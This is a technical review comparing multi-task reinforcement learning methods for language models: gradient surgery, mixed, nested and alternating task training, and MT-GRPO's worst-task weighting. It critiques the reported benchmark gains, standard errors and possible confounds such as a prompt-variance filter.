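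The gradients of the two tasks often had a negative inner product, so Cai and colleagues changed the update. Gradient surgery, an older technique, replaces a task's gradient g₁ by

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

whenever g₁·g₂ is negative, and does the same for g₂. This removes the part of each gradient that would harm the other task. The modular version makes the correction separately in each component of the network, such as one layer's attention block. Conflict in one component then does not alter the gradients in another where the tasks agree.

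Modular surgery raised the average over all eleven benchmarks from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama and from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen. Surgery on the whole gradient reached 30.1 and 44.2, so doing it by component accounted for little of the gain.

The Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares chat answers with reference answers, the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3, which accounts for about 3 points of the 4.5-point gain. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third task, ordinary mixing alone raised Qwen's chat average to 49.3, and modular surgery raised its overall average only from 44.6 to 45.0. Llama's still rose from 27.3 to 32.6. The evidence of harmful conflict is therefore reasonably strong for Llama but weak for Qwen.

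*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) also reports better results than standard multi-domain training after suppressing conflicting parts of later updates. The method changes the reward model too, so the overall improvement cannot be attributed to suppressing conflict alone.

### Size is not direction

Tasks' gradients can differ greatly in length without conflicting in direction, and vice versa. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) gives an example of the first case, from preference training of a model that both interprets and generates images. The gradients for the two abilities were almost orthogonal, but the image-generation gradient was 14 times longer, mainly because an image consists of 576 tokens and a text answer of 30 to 100.

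Suppose one task's gradient has length 5 and another's has length 0.5. If they are orthogonal, a small step along their sum improves the first task at a rate of 25 and the second at 0.25. The second task learns slowly, but the first doesn't interfere with it. If the cosine between the gradients is −0.6 instead, the second task's gradient still adds 0.25 to that task's rate, but the first task's gradient subtracts 1.5, so the second task gets worse. Gradient surgery shortens the gradients to 4 and 0.4 and lets both tasks improve, but one gradient is still ten times longer than the other.

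Wu and colleagues' 33-fold imbalance in squared length is therefore compatible with the nearly orthogonal updates that Zhu and colleagues found. But an angle near 90 degrees rules out harm only for small steps, not over a whole run. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* reports that later training stages reduced mathematics performance even though the cosine between whole-model gradients stayed near zero. A short return to mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to a specialist's, with little change in the other domains.

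The studies also compare different things. Wang and colleagues mainly ask whether mixing can match merged specialists, while Cai and colleagues ask whether a modified update can beat ordinary mixing. Mixing can match merged specialists and still do worse than a modified update. Merging also did worse than ordinary mixing in Cai and colleagues' Qwen experiments, averaging 31.4 against 40.4.

The choice of domains probably matters more. Mathematics, science and code all reward careful reasoning towards a checkable answer, whereas chat rewards a style that a reward model scores highly. Cai and colleagues also started from base models with no fine-tuning on example answers, while the other two groups started from models that could already reason at length. These differences may explain why training in sequence worked for Zhu and colleagues but not for Cai and colleagues, whose Qwen model's chat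 score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 once training moved on to mathematics. Model size is a less likely explanation, since Zhu and colleagues found little interference at 7 billion parameters. Longer training alone does not seem to cause conflict either, because the 1,000-step mixed run of Wang and colleagues was about twice as long as the runs with surgery.

### What a conjunctive objective could add

When tasks help one another, as in the runs of Wang and colleagues, the sum and the product of their success rates tend to rise together, so a conjunctive objective offers little advantage over an additive one. It could even do slightly worse by moving weight away from a strong task that was helping a weak one.

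When the tasks' gradients are orthogonal, reweighting changes how fast each task learns without making any task worse. A product or worst-task objective could help a slow task if training stops early, but the additive run should catch up with enough steps. A joint reward could still make tasks interfere even if their separate gradients never conflict, because a mistake on one task lowers the advantage of the whole rollout.

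Conjunctive weights matter most when gradients conflict. In the example with gradient lengths 5 and 0.5 and a cosine of −0.6, both tasks improve if the second has between 6 and about 17 times the weight of the first. If the first task has a success rate of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the sum of logarithms gives the second nine times the weight, and both improve. The plain sum makes the second task worse, and the worst-task objective makes the first worse because it follows the second alone. If the success rates were reversed, the logarithm would give more weight to the first task, which already dominates. Conjunctive weights depend on success rates, so they correct a conflict only when the task that the sum makes worse also has the lower success rate.

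Zhu and colleagues found one combination that seemed to conflict. They trained a model on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes and added its parameter changes to those of their mathematics model. The combined model scored 4.0 points below the mathematics specialist on AIME 2025 and 6.0 below the games specialist on games. Adding the updates for their original four tasks had lowered the AIME score by only 0.4 points. They also report a clash between games and code, but the code score fell by 3.3 points, almost the same as the 3.2-point drop in the four-task sum.

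## Mathematics and three games: mixed against nested training

When Zhu and colleagues added together updates trained separately on mathematics and logic games, the updates conflicted. In *GIFT*, Lyu and colleagues trained single models on a similar combination, and in the first version of the paper, from January 2026, they argued directly for a conjunctive objective. They write that mixed training optimises an "OR" objective, because it adds up the tasks' rewards and the model can raise the total by improving at whichever tasks it finds easy. Their "AND" alternative is nested training, which places the tasks one after another in a single episode, so the model has to do all of them well to earn the highest reward. In a later revision, they replaced nested training with training on one task at a time.

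### How a composite episode works

The mathematics problems came from the harder levels of an existing training set. In the matrix games, the model sees a table of two players' payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and chooses an action. It succeeds if the action belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. Tic-tac-toe follows the ordinary rules. In Who's the Spy, three of four players share a secret word and the fourth has a related one. The players describe their words over two rounds and then vote on who is the odd one out. The trained model succeeds if its side wins. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, played the opponents during training.

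A success earns 1 and a failure 0. A draw at tic-tac-toe earns 0.5, and the model loses 0.1 for a badly formatted answer. In a composite episode with two games, the model might attempt an algebra problem, then choose an action from a payoff table, then play up to five moves of tic-tac-toe. It receives one reward for the whole episode, the average of its three scores. If it solves the problem, picks an equilibrium action and loses at tic-tac-toe, the reward is 0.67. A draw would make the reward 0.83, and a win would make it 1.

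Lyu and colleagues call the objective an explicit "AND", but this reward is not a strict conjunction. With K tasks it is

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K,

where r₁ to r_K are the scores on the separate tasks. The expected value of R is the average of the tasks' expected scores, so nested training maximises an additive objective, just as mixed training does. The "AND" lies only in the episode, which always contains every task. The model does earn the highest reward only by succeeding at everything, but the same holds for a sum of separately earned rewards.

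### What the shared reward changes

Putting the tasks in one episode still changes the updates, because GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage. Suppose the model attempts one composite episode four times (the runs used groups of 16). The table shows the advantages under the nested reward, the advantages under an all-or-nothing reward, and the advantage the mathematics answer would get if GRPO compared it only with the other answers to the same problem.

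| Attempt | Mathematics | Matrix game | Tic-tac-toe | Nested reward | Advantage, nested reward | Advantage, all-or-nothing reward | Advantage of the mathematics answer on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | loss | 0.67 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| B | wrong | right | win | 0.67 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| C | right | right | win | 1 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| D | right | wrong | loss | 0.33 | −1.41 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

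Under the nested reward, B's wrong mathematics answer is not penalized because B won at tic-tac-toe, and D's right answer becomes less likely because D failed at both games. Mixed training avoids both errors. So within a single update, the nested reward lets success on one task make up for failure on another, while the supposed "OR" objective does not.

As with a joint reward, these mistakes average out over many groups, provided the result of the games does not depend on what the model wrote about the algebra problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, likewise explains that when a method weights every action in an episode by the same return, its estimate is unbiased but can have very high variance.

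The noise can be considerable. If three independent tasks have success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their scores have variances of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. The variance of the summed score is 0.43, nearly five times that of the hard task's score alone. The result of Who's the Spy also involves a good deal of luck because it depends on three other players, and this adds noise to the reward for the mathematics answer.

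Composite episodes seldom leave a whole group with equal rewards, but this gives them little benefit over mixed training. In a mixed run with groups of 16, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 has no successes in 19% of its groups, and those groups provide no gradient. In a group of composite episodes, 16 failed attempts at that task would still receive advantages, but only from the results of the other tasks. Those advantages would add noise and no information about how to do the hard task.

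GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects mixed and nested training differently. In a mixed run, Davis and Recht's weights are 3.3, 2 and 3.3 for the three success rates above. In a composite episode, GRPO divides by a single standard deviation, that of the averaged reward. For large groups and independent tasks, this gives each task the same weight, 1/√0.43, or about 1.5. Nested training is therefore closer to a plain sum than mixed training is and gives the hard task less extra weight.

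The episode could create a real dependence between tasks in one way. Everything the model has written stays part of the episode, so a long or confused mathematics answer might make the model play worse afterwards. Training would then discourage such answers even when they are correct. But this dependence comes from the order of the text and does not require the model to succeed at every task.

### The gain on general benchmarks

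Lyu and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics plus one game (matrix games), two games (matrix games and tic-tac-toe) or all three. They compared mixed and nested training for each model in each setting, making six comparisons, with at most 250 training iterations per run. The smaller model had a warm-up stage in the three-game setting.

They tested the models on the trained tasks and on four benchmarks of more general ability. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options per question. SocialIQA contains questions about people's motives in everyday situations. In CommonGen, the model writes a natural sentence containing a few given words, and GPT-4o compares it with a sentence written by a person.

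Nested training had the higher average on these four benchmarks in all six comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 64 times, so it is reasonable evidence of some benefit. The benefit varied a lot. For the smaller model it was 6.87 points with one game, 1.8 with two (40.31 against 38.49) and 0.75 with three (42.43 against 41.68). For the larger model with three games it was 1.9 points (55.84 against 53.90).

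The smallest of these gaps could easily be sampling error. The CommonGen scores are all multiples of 1/398, which suggests a test of 398 items. A score of about 30% then has a standard error of 2.3 points. If two models' errors are independent, CommonGen alone contributes a standard error of about 0.8 points to the difference between their four-benchmark averages. This is as large as the gap for the smaller model with all tasks.

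Lyu and colleagues give an average of 42.00 for the 7B model trained only on mathematics, but its four scores (66.51 on MMLU, 32.45 on MMLU-Pro, 35.18 on CommonGen and 75.90 on SocialIQA) average 52.5. The printed average greatly exaggerates the benefit of adding games. Nested training on mathematics and all three games beat mathematics alone by about 3 points, not 14. It beat the untrained model, which averaged 53.36, by 2.5 points.

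The larger model did even better when trained only on tic-tac-toe, averaging 56.26, higher than in any nested run. Matrix games alone gave 55.02. At this size, training on one simple game helped benchmark performance as much as any combination did, although Lyu and colleagues conclude that combining mathematics with games is necessary. Their conclusion fits the smaller model better. With two games and no mathematics, its nested average was 34.46, almost 6 points lower than with mathematics included. Yet mathematics alone gave the smaller model 38.34, practically the same as mixed training on mathematics and two games.

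Some of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from answering in the required format. SocialIQA questions have three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The untrained 1.5B model scored 27.64%, but after training on any one of the four tasks it scored between 60 and 66%. Training on mathematics raised the score as much as training on any other task, and it seems unlikely that mathematics more than doubled the model's understanding of social situations. For the larger model, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 75.5 on the MATH benchmark, while Lyu and colleagues measured 54.6 for the same untrained model on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from it. Their prompts or scoring must have lowered the model's score substantially. The mixed and nested models were tested in the same way, so the test setup does not explain the gap between them, but part of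 that gap could also come from how reliably each model follows the format.

Lyu and colleagues also illustrate the difference with a CommonGen item that requires a sentence containing "food", "front", "sit" and "table". The mixed model wrote, "Sara sits at the table in front of her plate of food." The nested model wrote about people who "place food in front of each other". Lyu and colleagues think the nested answer integrates the concepts more deeply, but the mixed one is at least as natural.

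### Joint performance on the trained tasks

The argument for an "AND" objective is that it should make the model good at all its training tasks together. A simple measure of this is the product of a model's scores on the tasks it trained on. By this measure, nested training usually did worse than mixed training. It did better in two of the six settings, the smaller model with one game and the larger model with three games.

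Its worst result came from the smaller model with mathematics and two games. The table also shows the scores of specialists, each trained on one task.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | Matrix games | Tic-tac-toe | Product of the three | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.2% | 7% | 1% | 0.0001 | 21.7 |
| Mixed training | 28.0% | 30% | 50% | 0.042 | 38.5 |
| Nested training | 16.2% | 20% | 16% | 0.005 | 40.3 |
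| Separate specialists | 43.2% | 44% | 75% | – | – |

The mixed model scored higher than the nested model on every trained task, so its scores also had a higher sum, product and minimum. The product was eight times the nested model's. The nested model was no better at mathematics than before training, although every nested episode included a mathematics problem.

A similar loss appeared when Lyu and colleagues trained the smaller model on just the two games, without mathematics. Mixed training reached 49% on matrix games and 51% on tic-tac-toe, while nested training reached 24% and 22%. Nested training's average on the general benchmarks was 1.3 points higher than mixed training's. Lyu and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that nesting also works without mathematics, but that is true only of the general benchmarks.

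Each game score comes from 100 rounds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting such results with standard errors. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points for one score and about 7 for the difference between two models, so a gap of less than 14 points could well be chance. The ten-point difference on matrix games in the table is therefore inconclusive. The 34-point difference on tic-tac-toe is more than five standard errors, and the gap in mathematics, measured on 500 problems, is more than four.

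Products magnify these errors. If a model scores 40% on each of three games, the standard error of the product is about 21% of its value. One model's product must then be roughly 1.8 times another's before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The number of settings each method won is therefore a rough guide, and narrow wins for either method are weak evidence. The large losses in the smaller model are harder to attribute to chance.

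Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that mixed training may give stronger results on the trained tasks, and explain that nested training "prioritizes balanced optimization across tasks". But in the table, the nested model has both a lower weakest score and a lower product of scores than the mixed model, and better balance should improve at least one of these. The nested model's three scores are closer together mainly because the strong ones fell.

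Some of the loss may come from the way the models were tested. In nested training, every task after the first follows the text of another task, but the tests present each task alone. A model could learn to play tic-tac-toe at the end of a long episode and play worse when no other task comes before it. Nobody measured how often the nested model completed a whole composite episode, which is what it was trained to do and where it would have the best chance of beating the mixed model.

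Lyu and colleagues expected task order to make no difference, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. They tested this by swapping the order of mathematics and matrix games with the larger model. The averages on general benchmarks were close, at 54.95 and 54.59, but the matrix-game score rose from 43% to 58%. That 15-point difference is about two standard errors, so it could still be chance. If it is real, task order affects performance on a trained task even though the reward formula does not depend on it.

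### Smooth curves

Lyu and colleagues also claim that nested training is more stable than mixed training. They compared the two methods' training curves for the 7B model trained on mathematics, matrix games and tic-tac-toe. The mixed run did better on these tasks early on but then, by their account, gradually collapsed towards particular tasks such as matrix games. Its gradients became unstable and its entropy (a measure of how varied the model's outputs are) fell quickly. The nested run's gradients stayed stable and its entropy remained higher throughout.

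Unsteady gradients are a reasonable concern. The training framework for these runs came from *RAGEN*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tasks such as moving boxes through a maze. In their runs, sudden spikes in gradient length usually meant that training had collapsed permanently. They also found that entropy declined steadily when a model was learning well, and that rapid rises or erratic changes often accompanied a collapse. By that standard, high entropy alone does not show that training is healthy.

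Later work gives even less reason to treat high entropy as a success. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can produce varied reasoning for each prompt while writing much the same things for different prompts. Entropy then stays high even though the reasoning no longer depends on the problem. Across the paper's runs, final performance had a weak negative correlation with entropy (−0.11 to −0.14) and a positive correlation with a measure of how closely the reasoning depends on the prompt (+0.39).

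Slower learning would also keep entropy high. A model usually becomes more certain of its answers as it learns a task, and the nested run was behind on the trained tasks early in training. Noisier advantages, each spread over several tasks, would slow learning in this way. Slower learning might also help explain the general benchmark results, since a model that changes less while learning its training tasks has less opportunity to damage its other abilities. Stopping a mixed run earlier might give the same benefit, since Lyu and colleagues' curves show the mixed run doing well before it deteriorates.

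Mixing tasks in a batch does not have to be unstable. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained agents on batches with a fixed quota of examples from each task, and training stayed stable. When the same system alternated between tasks, tool use began to fail and rewards collapsed. The objective was additive in both cases. Fixed quotas, like nested training, include every task in every update.

### A filter that could explain the difference

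The mixed runs had no such guarantee because Lyu and colleagues used a filter that came with the training framework. After each round of rollouts, the filter keeps only the 25% of prompts whose rewards vary most. Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced it to avoid updating on prompts that the model always or never solves, and they warned that keeping so few might not suit every task.

In a mixed run, the filter compares prompts from different tasks. The variance of a binary reward is largest at a success rate of 0.5, so prompts from half-learned tasks pass and the others tend to be removed. If three tasks with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 contribute equal numbers of prompts, with groups of 16, binomial probabilities imply that more than 99% of the surviving prompts would come from the middle task. The model would then train almost exclusively on that task, even though the objective gives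 the three tasks' rewards equal weight.

That could easily look like a collapse towards matrix games. The 7B model reached only 64% on them even when trained on nothing else, so they may have stayed half-learned and kept passing the filter throughout the run. The model is more likely to solve a given mathematics problem either always or never. In nested training, the filter cannot remove a task because every composite prompt contains all of them. A mixed run that applied the filter within each task would have the same protection, and would show whether nesting has any benefit beyond it. Counting the surviving prompts from each task in the original mixed runs would take even less work.

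Answer length is another possible cause. The framework's GRPO loss averages over the tokens within each rollout, so in a mixed run with three tasks, every prompt that passes the filter counts equally, however short its answer. In a composite episode, the average covers the tokens from all the tasks. If a matrix-game answer takes up 200 tokens of a 2,000-token episode, its share of the loss is 10%, whereas matrix games would have a third in an unfiltered mixed run. Nesting would then limit improvement on matrix games simply because their answers are short. Lowering the weight on matrix games in a mixed run would test this.

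### The comparisons that are missing

The amount of training may also have differed between the methods. One composite episode with four tasks contains four attempts, and it can take up to ten turns if each task keeps its own limit. If both methods ran the same number of episodes, the nested model would practise each task four times as often as the mixed model. It would have a quarter as many separate groups to learn from if the number of attempts were equal instead. Lyu and colleagues write that both methods involved an equal number of tasks, but the methods could still have used different numbers of rollouts or tokens.

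Longer episodes could help even without combining different tasks, for instance by teaching a model to keep following instructions after a lot of text. One could test this by training on episodes that contain several mathematics problems, or several rounds of the same game, and checking for the same gain on the general benchmarks.

Each setting also needs several training runs. Lyu and colleagues fixed the random seed that generates the prompts, which helps others reproduce a run but does not show how much the result would change with another seed. They do not report repeated runs. The standard errors above cover only variation across test questions and game rounds, so variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

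Testing the argument about "AND" and "OR" requires comparing two rewards on the same composite episodes. Nested training already uses the additive reward, so the missing run would use an all-or-nothing reward and keep everything else about the episodes the same. Any difference between the two runs would then come from the conjunction.

The smaller model was too weak for such a run without a long warm-up. Its scores before training imply that, if its successes are independent, it would succeed at mathematics, matrix games and tic-tac-toe in the same episode about once in 8,000 attempts. The 7B model started with 54.6% on mathematics and 40% on each of the two games, so by the same calculation it would complete about one episode in eleven. At that rate, 77% of groups of 16 episodes would contain at least one success, which is enough for the model to learn from an all-or-nothing reward.

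## The same experiment revised: one task at a time

By mid-2026, Lyu and colleagues had dropped nested training and the argument about "AND" and "OR" objectives. Their revised paper proposes Coordinated Subtask Training (CST), in which each episode contains one task and each update uses episodes from one task. They kept the tasks, models and benchmarks, so the revision shows whether a method without a shared reward can match the gains they had credited to nesting.

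### The algorithm

CST trains the model on the tasks in a fixed cycle. The model attempts a batch of mathematics problems and GRPO updates it. The updated model then plays the matrix games, GRPO updates it again, and so on through the remaining tasks. The block length is the number of consecutive updates on one task before the switch. Lyu and colleagues used a block length of 1 for the 7B model and 4 for the 1.5B model, to let the smaller model consolidate each task before moving on. CST is an additive method because no reward depends on success at more than one task.

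They give two reasons why CST should beat mixed training. The first is that a mixed batch distorts each task's learning signal, because quantities such as advantages are estimated across tasks with different rewards and episode lengths. This problem doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, which are computed by comparing only attempts at the same prompt, but it does affect the filter described above, which can discard nearly all the prompts of some tasks in a mixed run. Under CST the filter compares prompts within one task, so every task keeps its share of the updates.

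The second reason is that taking the tasks in turn should favour parameters at which their gradients agree.

### How one step changes the next gradient

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected rewards on two tasks, g₁ and g₂ their gradients at the starting parameters θ, and η the learning rate. One mixed step leads to θ + η(g₁ + g₂). CST first moves to θ + ηg₁, where the second task's gradient is slightly different. The difference is approximately ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of J₂. After the second step the parameters are

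θ + η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

Taking the tasks in the opposite order gives η²H₁g₂ as the last term. By the product rule, H₂g₁ + H₁g₂ is the gradient of the inner product g₁·g₂, so the average over the two orders is

θ + η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2) ∇(g₁·g₂).

A CST cycle therefore acts roughly like one mixed step on the objective J₁ + J₂ + (η/2) g₁·g₂. The extra term favors a larger inner product between the two tasks' gradients, which makes a small step on one task help the other more. A positive inner product also grows when the gradients get longer, so the term does not always reduce the angle between them.

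The argument comes from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), which contains the same expansion for Reptile, an algorithm that prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly. Reptile takes several steps on different batches from the same task, so the extra term causes progress on one batch to carry over to the others. Lyu and colleagues use different tasks instead of different batches.

### How much alignment could explain

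The alignment term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while ordinary progress shrinks only in proportion to it. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of cycles would therefore leave ordinary progress about the same but halve the total alignment effect. If CST is better because of alignment, CST's advantage should shrink in such a run.

Mixed training also produces some of this alignment term when one step is split into several smaller ones. Splitting it into n steps gives 1 − 1/n of CST's alignment term, so two steps give half and four give three quarters. The split also adds terms that favour larger gradients on each task. A fair comparison therefore needs equal numbers of updates. Lyu and colleagues line up one mixed step with four CST updates in their training curves. If the runs themselves had that ratio, the extra updates could account for some of CST's gain.

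The derivation also averages over task orders, although CST uses a fixed order. With two tasks this hardly matters, because the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2 becomes the reverse order when counted from its second step. With three or more tasks, a fixed cycle always runs in the same direction, so part of the second-order term is unrelated to alignment.

The optimiser is a bigger problem. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but Lyu and colleagues trained with Adam, which updates the parameters using a running average of recent gradients. At their setting of 0.9, the newest gradient makes up 10% of that average. If the average carries over between tasks, as it normally does, and the four tasks have gradients of similar size, then with a block length of 1 about 29% of the average comes from the current task and 26%, 24% and 21% from the other three. The 7B model's "task-specific" updates were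 then close to mixed ones. Even on the last update of a block of four updates, the current task would supply only 42%.

Adam also makes it hard to judge the size of the alignment effect from the learning rate, because Adam rescales each parameter's step. Measuring how much one task's update changes the next task's gradient would show how large the effect is.

### Results and a baseline that moved

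CST had a higher average than mixed training on the four general benchmarks in all six comparisons. The gains ranged from 2.3 to 5.5 points for the smaller model and from 2.8 to 4.4 for the larger one. For the runs on mathematics and all three games, the two versions of the paper give these averages:

| Model | Mixed, first version | Nested, first version | Mixed, revision | CST, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
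| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.68 | 42.43 | 38.55 | 40.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.90 | 55.84 | 52.99 | 57.39 |

The mixed-training baseline fell by 3.13 points for the smaller model, about four times the 0.75-point gain that nesting had shown for that model. Compared with the old baseline, CST is 0.85 points worse. For the larger model, the baseline fell by 0.91 points, and CST still gains 3.5 points over the old baseline.

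Lyu and colleagues give no reason for the change. A new way of scoring the benchmarks is an unlikely explanation, because the smaller model's mixed run on mathematics and two games has the same scores in both versions. They may have retrained the all-task models. If they did, and used the same method both times, then two mixed runs can differ by more than the 2.28 points that separate CST from mixed training for the smaller model.

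That 2.28-point gain also comes entirely from CommonGen, the sentence-writing test, where the score rose from 17.09% to 28.89%. The other three scores together fell slightly. The larger model improved on all four benchmarks, most of all on MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 36.44% to 44.08%. About half of that improvement comes from avoiding the drop that mixed training had caused from the untrained model's 40.17%.

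With games added, the larger model averaged 57.39, which is 4.9 points above the correct average of 52.5 for mathematics alone. Lyu and colleagues credit games with a larger gain because they use 42.00 as the mathematics average, the same miscalculated figure as in the first version. CST on all four tasks beat training on tic-tac-toe alone by only 1.1 points, though no nested run had beaten it at all.

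CST also did better on the trained tasks, where nesting had usually done worse than mixed training. These are the scores from the revised all-task runs:

| Model and method | Mathematics | Matrix games | Tic-tac-toe | Who's the Spy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mixed | 35.8% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 0.007 |
| 1.5B, CST | 31.8% | 55% | 80% | 41% | 0.057 |
| 7B, untrained | 54.6% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 0.022 |
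| 7B, mixed | 56.6% | 52% | 27% | 34% | 0.027 |
| 7B, CST | 57.8% | 49% | 36% | 42% | 0.043 |

In five of the six settings, CST had both a higher product of scores and a higher weakest score than mixed training. The exception was the larger model with mathematics and matrix games. So CST, an additive method, improved the two quantities that conjunctive objectives are meant to raise.

The evidence is much stronger for the smaller model. Its gains of 52 points on tic-tac-toe and 24 on Who's the Spy are far larger than chance would produce in 100 rounds. The larger model's scores on individual games differ by at most 9 points between the two methods, which could be chance. Even if CST brought some coordination to the larger model, it did not make that model good at all four tasks. The model scored 36% on tic-tac-toe, no better than before training, while a specialist reached 78%.

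### When taking turns made training collapse

*Maco-RL* reports the opposite result, that alternating between tasks was less stable than mixing them. Both runs started from Qwen3.5-27B after a first stage of reinforcement learning and continued training on four kinds of agent work: repairing code, using a Linux terminal, automating office tasks and adding features to software. Each update used 32 task instances with eight rollouts per instance. The alternating run took all 32 instances from one kind of work and switched to another at the next update, while the mixed run took eight from each kind.

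In the alternating run, entropy peaked at step 16 and then fell sharply. By step 25 the reward on office tasks had dropped to zero, and the model was failing to use its tools correctly. In the mixed run, entropy declined over training and the office reward stayed stable.

The researchers' explanation is that office episodes can become outdated before the model trains on them. To save time, a separate copy of the model generates episodes while training continues, so an update may use episodes from an older version of the model. In the alternating run, three updates on other tasks come between office updates. Those updates can change how the model calls its tools, so that the old office episodes no longer resemble what the current model would do. When every update includes some office tasks, their gradient can counteract such changes.

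This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it. The researchers write that they refreshed the copy after training on all four kinds of work. If both runs followed this rule literally, the mixed run got a fresh copy after every update and the alternating run only after every fourth. The mixed run would then have had newer episodes as well as any benefit from combining the tasks' gradients. Refreshing the copy equally often in both runs would separate the two effects.

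Office rewards had also collapsed repeatedly during the first stage, even though every batch was mixed. The researchers blamed those collapses on a lenient AI grader, which gave one episode full marks even though the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls in it. Training became stable after they made the first malformed call end the episode with a reward of zero. The second stage also used stricter grading, so the same fault is a less likely cause of the later collapse.

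The result is consistent with CST, where the model generates each task's episodes after the previous task's update, so training on other tasks does not make those episodes out of date. Alternating may therefore be risky only when generation does not wait for training. But the two experiments also differ in model size and in the kind of work, and *Maco-RL* did not test alternating with fresh episodes.

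### What is left of the conjunctive explanation

CST and nested training produced similar averages on the general benchmarks. CST scored higher for the larger model with all tasks (57.39 to 55.84) and for the smaller one with two games (41.13 to 40.31). Nested training scored higher for the smaller model with all tasks (42.43 to 40.83) and for the larger one with one game (54.95 to 54.43). Since CST achieved similar averages without a shared reward, the gains from nested training may not have come from requiring success on several tasks at once.

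The revision shows that the explanation did not depend closely on the method. In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues still attribute CST's better sentences to making the model "jointly consider multiple objectives within a single trajectory". That explanation described nested training, but each CST episode has only one task.

The filter is a simpler explanation for both methods' gains, because it cannot remove a task from training under either method. The missing control is still a mixed run that filters each task's prompts separately, but it would now also need as many updates as CST.

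Another additive alternative is the per-task normalisation that Zhang and colleagues used in *AgentRL*. It keeps the mixed update but rescales each token's advantage A by

Ã = (A − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of all the token advantages for task i in the batch. Applied to GRPO, it gives more weight to tasks with many zero-gradient prompts. If only a quarter of a task's groups have differing rewards and all answers are equally long, σᵢ is 0.5 and the remaining advantages double. This happens whether the other prompts are too hard or already mastered, so the method does not specifically favour weak tasks as a conjunctive objective does.

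With this normalisation, Zhang and colleagues' single 14-billion-parameter model averaged 67.7% on five agent tasks, almost matching the 67.8% from choosing the best of five specialists for each task. The mixed model in *Maco-RL*, which used fixed quotas instead, averaged 68.4% on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for three specialists that used about the same total computation. Both results show that an additive objective can preserve performance on every task without a joint reward.

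Lyu and colleagues compared CST with Zhang and colleagues' normalisation only on the smaller model and with only one or two games, not on the larger model or the full set of tasks. Normalisation cannot restore a task whose prompts the filter has already removed. If the filter ran first, an advantage for CST would therefore not show that aligned gradients caused it.

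## Training for the weakest task

Fixed quotas and per-task normalisation keep every task in the update, but they do not account for how well the model performs each task. Multi-Task GRPO (MT-GRPO), which Ramesh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, changes each task's share of the batch to raise the lowest task score. It still keeps each task's prompts and rewards separate, as ordinary mixed training does.

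### The objective and its trade-off

Ramesh and colleagues start from a compromise between the average and the minimum. They maximise the average of the tasks' expected rewards J₁ to J_K on the condition that no two of them differ by more than a tolerance ε. Turning the condition into a penalty gives a problem in which the trainer maximises over the model's parameters, and minimises over the task weights z, the quantity

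z₁J₁ + … + z_K J_K + ε × (a penalty for unequal weights).

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The paper has a minus sign before the penalty, but minimising over z would then favour unequal weights, and the condition implies a plus sign.

With two tasks, the weights stay equal while the rewards differ by less than ε, and the objective is the average. If the rewards differ by more than ε, all the weight moves to the weaker task. At ε = 0, the objective is the worst-task objective for any number of tasks.

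That strict version trained badly. In a three-task run, the weight on the worst task quickly rose towards 1 and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown got almost no training after the early steps. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, consider the same problem in simulated robot control and give three reasons to expect difficulty in training. First, the objective has a kink wherever the worst task changes, which can make training unstable. Second, training on one task doesn't necessarily improve the others. Third, the trainer estimates each task's score from episodes, so the estimate is unreliable for a task the agent rarely attempts.

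### How the weights change

MT-GRPO therefore moves the weights a little at a time. It stores a number ξₖ for each task and sets zₖ in proportion to exp(ξₖ). After each update of the model, it does the following:

1. Measure the task's average reward Jₖ and its improvement Iₖ, the amount by which the update raised the task's GRPO objective.
2. Combine them into a score sₖ = Iₖ + λJₖ.
3. Subtract β zₖ(sₖ − s̄) from ξₖ, where β is a step size and s̄ is the average score under the current weights.
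4. Recompute the weights, which set the tasks' shares of the next batch.

A task with a below-average score gains weight. Suppose three equally weighted tasks have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, none is improving, and λ is 0.2. Their scores are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02, so weight moves from the strongest task to the weakest. If the weakest task had just improved by 0.1, its score would be 0.12. The middle task would then have the lowest score and gain the most weight. Raising λ puts more emphasis on low rewards relative to slow improvement.

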